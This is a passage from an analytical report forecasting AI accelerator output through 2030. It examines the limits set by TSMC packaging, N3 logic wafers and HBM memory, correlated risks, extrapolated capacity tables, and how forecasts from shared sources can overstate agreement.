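The first row describes Nvidia's original plan for Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia has probably dropped. TrendForce has since given a figure of 384 GB, and later reports give even lower ones. A forecaster working in early 2026 would have found memory per accelerator to be by far the most important assumption, but with 384 GB it is the least important.

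AI's share of N3 is then the most important assumption still open. SemiAnalysis expects the share to rise steeply, but Patel also says that TSMC would rather give wafers to server processors than to AI chips, because it sees processors as steadier long-term business. He says, for example, that TSMC is keener to supply Amazon's Graviton processors than its Trainium accelerators. If TSMC does favor processors, AI's share could fall short of 86%.

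A single favourable change has much less effect. When two inputs are about equally scarce, a setback in either lowers output, but a large increase requires improvements in both. Cutting every accelerator to 192 GB would raise the memory limit to 27.6 million, but output would rise by only 2% before logic became the limit. An N3 die yield of 70% would raise the logic limit to 30.5 million but would not increase output, because memory is already the limit. Both changes together would raise output by 32%, to the 27.0 million that packaging allows.

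A forecast made from the middle value of each input is slightly too high on average, because the scarcest input limits output. Suppose logic and memory are each equally likely to allow 18 or 23 million accelerators, independently of each other. Using the middle value of each gives a forecast of 20.5 million. But output reaches 23 million only when both are high, which happens a quarter of the time, so average output is 19.25 million.

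### When one cause affects several inputs

Forecasters often give each input its own range and combine the ranges as if they were independent. But late equipment can affect several inputs at once. Logic and DRAM factories both need EUV machines, and TrendForce reports that the CoWoS shortage has spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials. KGI lists land, trained staff, cleanrooms and construction among the limits on TSMC's expansion, all of which every kind of factory needs.

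Treating such risks as independent can overstate the danger. Suppose all three inputs are equally scarce, and each has a 20% chance of losing a fifth of its output. With independent risks, the chance that at least one input falls short is

> 1 − 0.8³ = 49%

If a single cause delays foundry, packaging and memory capacity together or not at all, the chance of a delay is only 20%. Accelerator output falls by a fifth whether one input is delayed or all three are, because the scarcest input limits production.

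Within one input, treating problems that share a cause as independent overstates the chance that something goes wrong and understates the chance of a large loss. Late equipment, for example, reduces the number of wafers a factory makes and leaves engineers less time to improve yields on the new lines. If each problem has a 20% chance of occurring and would cut output by 20%, a forecaster who treats them as independent finds a 4% chance of suffering both and losing 36% of output. If late equipment causes both, that chance is 20%.

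A delay in one input can also ease the limit set by another. Early in 2026, SK hynix's HBM4 was running late, and KGI cut its estimate of Rubin's share of Nvidia's packaging from over half to under half. JPMorgan lowered its Rubin forecast for the same reason and raised its forecast for B300 systems, which use an older memory generation and N5 wafers. In the 2027 calculation, moving 10% of all accelerators from Rubin to the B300 would raise the logic limit from 20.9 to 24.8 million. A model that draws each input separately but keeps the chip mix fixed leaves out this adjustment.

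### Extending the calculation to 2030

Company plans cover only the first part of the period. The table shows where they run out.

| Company | Last published plan or figure | Extrapolation begins |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, packaging | its own growth rate to 2027; a press report of 260,000 wafers a month for 2028 | 2028, or 2029 with the press report |
| TSMC, logic | N3 factory dates and an N2 and A16 growth rate, both to 2028 | 2029 |
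| SK hynix | doubling memory capacity within five years, without yearly figures | 2028 |
| Samsung | a new factory, P5, in late 2027 or 2028, without a wafer count | 2028 |
| Micron | 25,000 wafers a month in Hiroshima from late 2027 | 2028 |
| ASML | a possible 30% increase in 2028 | 2029 |

TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to open a packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, but gives no capacity for it. The South Korean outlet Digital Today reports a forecast that most new memory lines will reach full operation in 2027 or 2028. Growth after that depends on factories the memory makers have not yet equipped.

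The extension keeps the 2027 chip mix, so a future package with twice the silicon, memory and interposer area counts as two accelerators. It makes these assumptions:

- **Packaging:** TSMC has 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 260,000 a year later, the figure AsiaAI.FYI relays, and then keeps growing by 30% a year.
- **Logic:** in 2028 AI gets 90% of 2.7 million N3 wafers and 25% of 2.0 million N2 and A16 wafers. Its supply then grows by 25% a year, Dean's rate for a period when wafers limit production. The two shares and the N3 total are illustrative.
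- **Memory:** DRAM wafers grow by 15% a year, and HBM's share of them rises from 30% at the end of 2027, as TrendForce forecasts, to 40% in 2030.

| Millions of accelerators, 2027 mix | Packaging allows | Logic allows | Memory allows | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 27 | 21 | 20.5 | mostly published plans |
| 2028 | 37 | 29 | 26 | plans for logic, part extrapolation for the rest |
| 2029 | 48 | 37 | 33 | extrapolation |
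| 2030 | 63 | 46 | 41 | extrapolation |

Memory stays the binding input throughout, though whether it limits production more than logic does depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet. If memory makers start from the low case for 2027, keep HBM at 30% of their wafers and get a quarter fewer gigabytes from each wafer, memory would allow only 21 million accelerators in 2030. In the high case for logic, capacity grows to 50 million accelerators, which memory could match only by expanding faster than in the table.

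41 million accelerators would need about 115 gigawatts even if each drew as much power as a Rubin. That is well below Patel's 200 gigawatts and close to the 120 estimated earlier from ASML's guidance, assuming half the machines serve AI.

If chips stopped improving after 2027, 41 million accelerators would equal about 175 million H100s. If chips kept improving by 35% a year, the same number would equal about 430 million. The older forecasts, converted earlier to 220 and 310 million, both fall within this range. So for 2030, the assumed rate of chip improvement matters as much as the factory plans.

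### Differences of definition and real disagreements

Forecasts that measure different things can agree by coincidence. In 2025, DIGITIMES forecast packaging capacity of 1.313 million wafers in 2026, and investors quoted by TrendForce in April 2026 put it at about 1.3 million. The DIGITIMES figure covers CoWoS and similar packaging from all companies worldwide, while the investors' figure covers only TSMC. DIGITIMES expected TSMC to have only 88,000 wafers a month of capacity at the end of 2026, about a third less than the current estimate of 130,000.

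The estimates of packaging capacity outside TSMC probably differ because they count different steps. JPMorgan expects other companies to provide 12,000 to 15,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, whereas TrendForce's June estimate was 50,000 to 60,000. JPMorgan counts only the step that places chips on the interposer, while TrendForce may also include lines that only mount finished interposers on substrates. By JPMorgan's count, outside companies add about a tenth to TSMC's capacity.

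Rubin Ultra's memory per GPU is shrinking partly because the definition of one GPU has changed. Patel and colleagues gave 1 TB per GPU when Nvidia planned to put four GPU dies on one interposer. Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Monthly Intelligence Report April 2026* (2026) describes a switch to two dies per interposer, with the interposers then joined in a larger module. TrendForce's 384 GB would fit a two-die unit with eight 12-layer stacks of 4 GB memory dies. If TrendForce is counting two-die units, memory per GPU falls by 63%, but memory per GPU die falls by only 25%, from 256 GB to 192 GB.

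The estimates for TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2027 differ mainly because analysts made them at different times. KGI estimated 155,000 wafers a month, then raised its estimate to 170,000 in March. By July, equipment makers were giving 200,000 as the low end of the range.

A more serious disagreement concerns how much HBM a wafer yields. TrendForce expects HBM to take 22% of DRAM wafers and supply 9% of DRAM bits at the end of 2026, and 30% and 13% a year later. These shares imply how many times more bits a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds:

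> 2026: (91 ÷ 78) ÷ (9 ÷ 22) = 2.9
>
> 2027: (87 ÷ 70) ÷ (13 ÷ 30) = 2.9

Chiam and colleagues, by contrast, expect a ratio of nearly four with HBM4. Rounding in TrendForce's percentages doesn't explain the gap, because it could only put TrendForce's ratio between about 2.6 and 3.1. If TrendForce is right about wafers but the ratio is four, HBM supply in 2027 would be 28% lower, enough for 14.7 million accelerators instead of 20.5 million. The actual difference would be smaller, because memory makers will still produce some HBM3E.

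### Forecasts that share sources

When forecasts rely on the same reports, their agreement is weak confirmation. Chen and 东方财富网 both give 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month for 2027, but both articles trace back to DIGITIMES, so they count as one estimate. TrendForce gives 170,000, citing the Taiwanese site TechNews, which cites institutional investors. KGI had published the same number in March and may be one of those investors.

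The models have the same problem. Epoch AI draws on TrendForce and DIGITIMES as well as SemiWiki for year-end packaging capacities, so none of these outlets can independently confirm its results. Patel's 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt is consistent with the 6.4 Rubins per wafer in Chiam and colleagues' scenario, but both figures come from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates. If SemiAnalysis's assumed yield for Rubin is wrong, both figures are wrong, and so is the logic limit in the 2027 calculation.

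A simple example shows how little extra forecasts help. Suppose five forecasts each have a typical error of 20%. If the errors are independent, averaging the five reduces the typical error to about 9%. If 15 points of each error come from a shared source, the remaining independent part is about 13 points, because independent errors combine as squares (15² + 13² ≈ 20²). Averaging shrinks only that part:

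> √(15² + 13² ÷ 5) = 16%

Company accounts are a better check because they don't depend on the trade press. Epoch AI's revenue-based estimate of N3 wafers for 2025 is only about 8% above SemiAnalysis's, and the gap could easily have been much larger.

### Capacity plans already contain a demand forecast

The three inputs in the 2027 calculation aren't fully separate, because TSMC plans some of them together. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC sets its packaging capacity with the N3 shortage in mind, since extra packaging lines would be useless without wafers to feed them. Analysts also link the two. Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025) reports that the bank raised its estimate for 2026 from 100,000 wafers a month to between 120,000 and 130,000 to match the growth in 3 nm production. A match between that estimate and N3 capacity is therefore not independent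 evidence that the two are in balance.

This planning is another reason to doubt the 32% packaging surplus. TSMC is unlikely to build that many lines if there won't be enough wafers or memory to use them, so it probably expects larger packages, more processors that use CoWoS, or more logic and memory than the middle case assumes.

The plans also reflect customer orders, so TSMC's allocation shows who ordered early and who could get memory, as well as how much its factories can make. Nvidia got most of the N3 supply by ordering early, and Patel says TSMC first checked with memory and circuit board makers that Nvidia could get enough of their products. When Google later asked for more, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% extra for 2026.

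JPMorgan's reasoning about TPU shipments is nearly circular. The bank raised its shipment forecast because TSMC was adding packaging capacity, and it attributed the added capacity mainly to demand for custom chips such as the TPU. The higher capacity and the higher shipments are therefore not independent evidence, though the forecast would still be sound if the orders were firm.

Capacity plans would therefore shrink if customers cut their orders, though with a delay. For example, if TSMC stopped ordering packaging equipment at the end of 2026, tools already on order would keep arriving for about eight months, raising capacity from 130,000 to about 177,000 wafers a month. Output in 2027 would be only 2% below the 1.98 million wafers expected from steady growth to 200,000 a month, but output in 2028 would be 2.12 million wafers, 23% below the expected 2.76 million.
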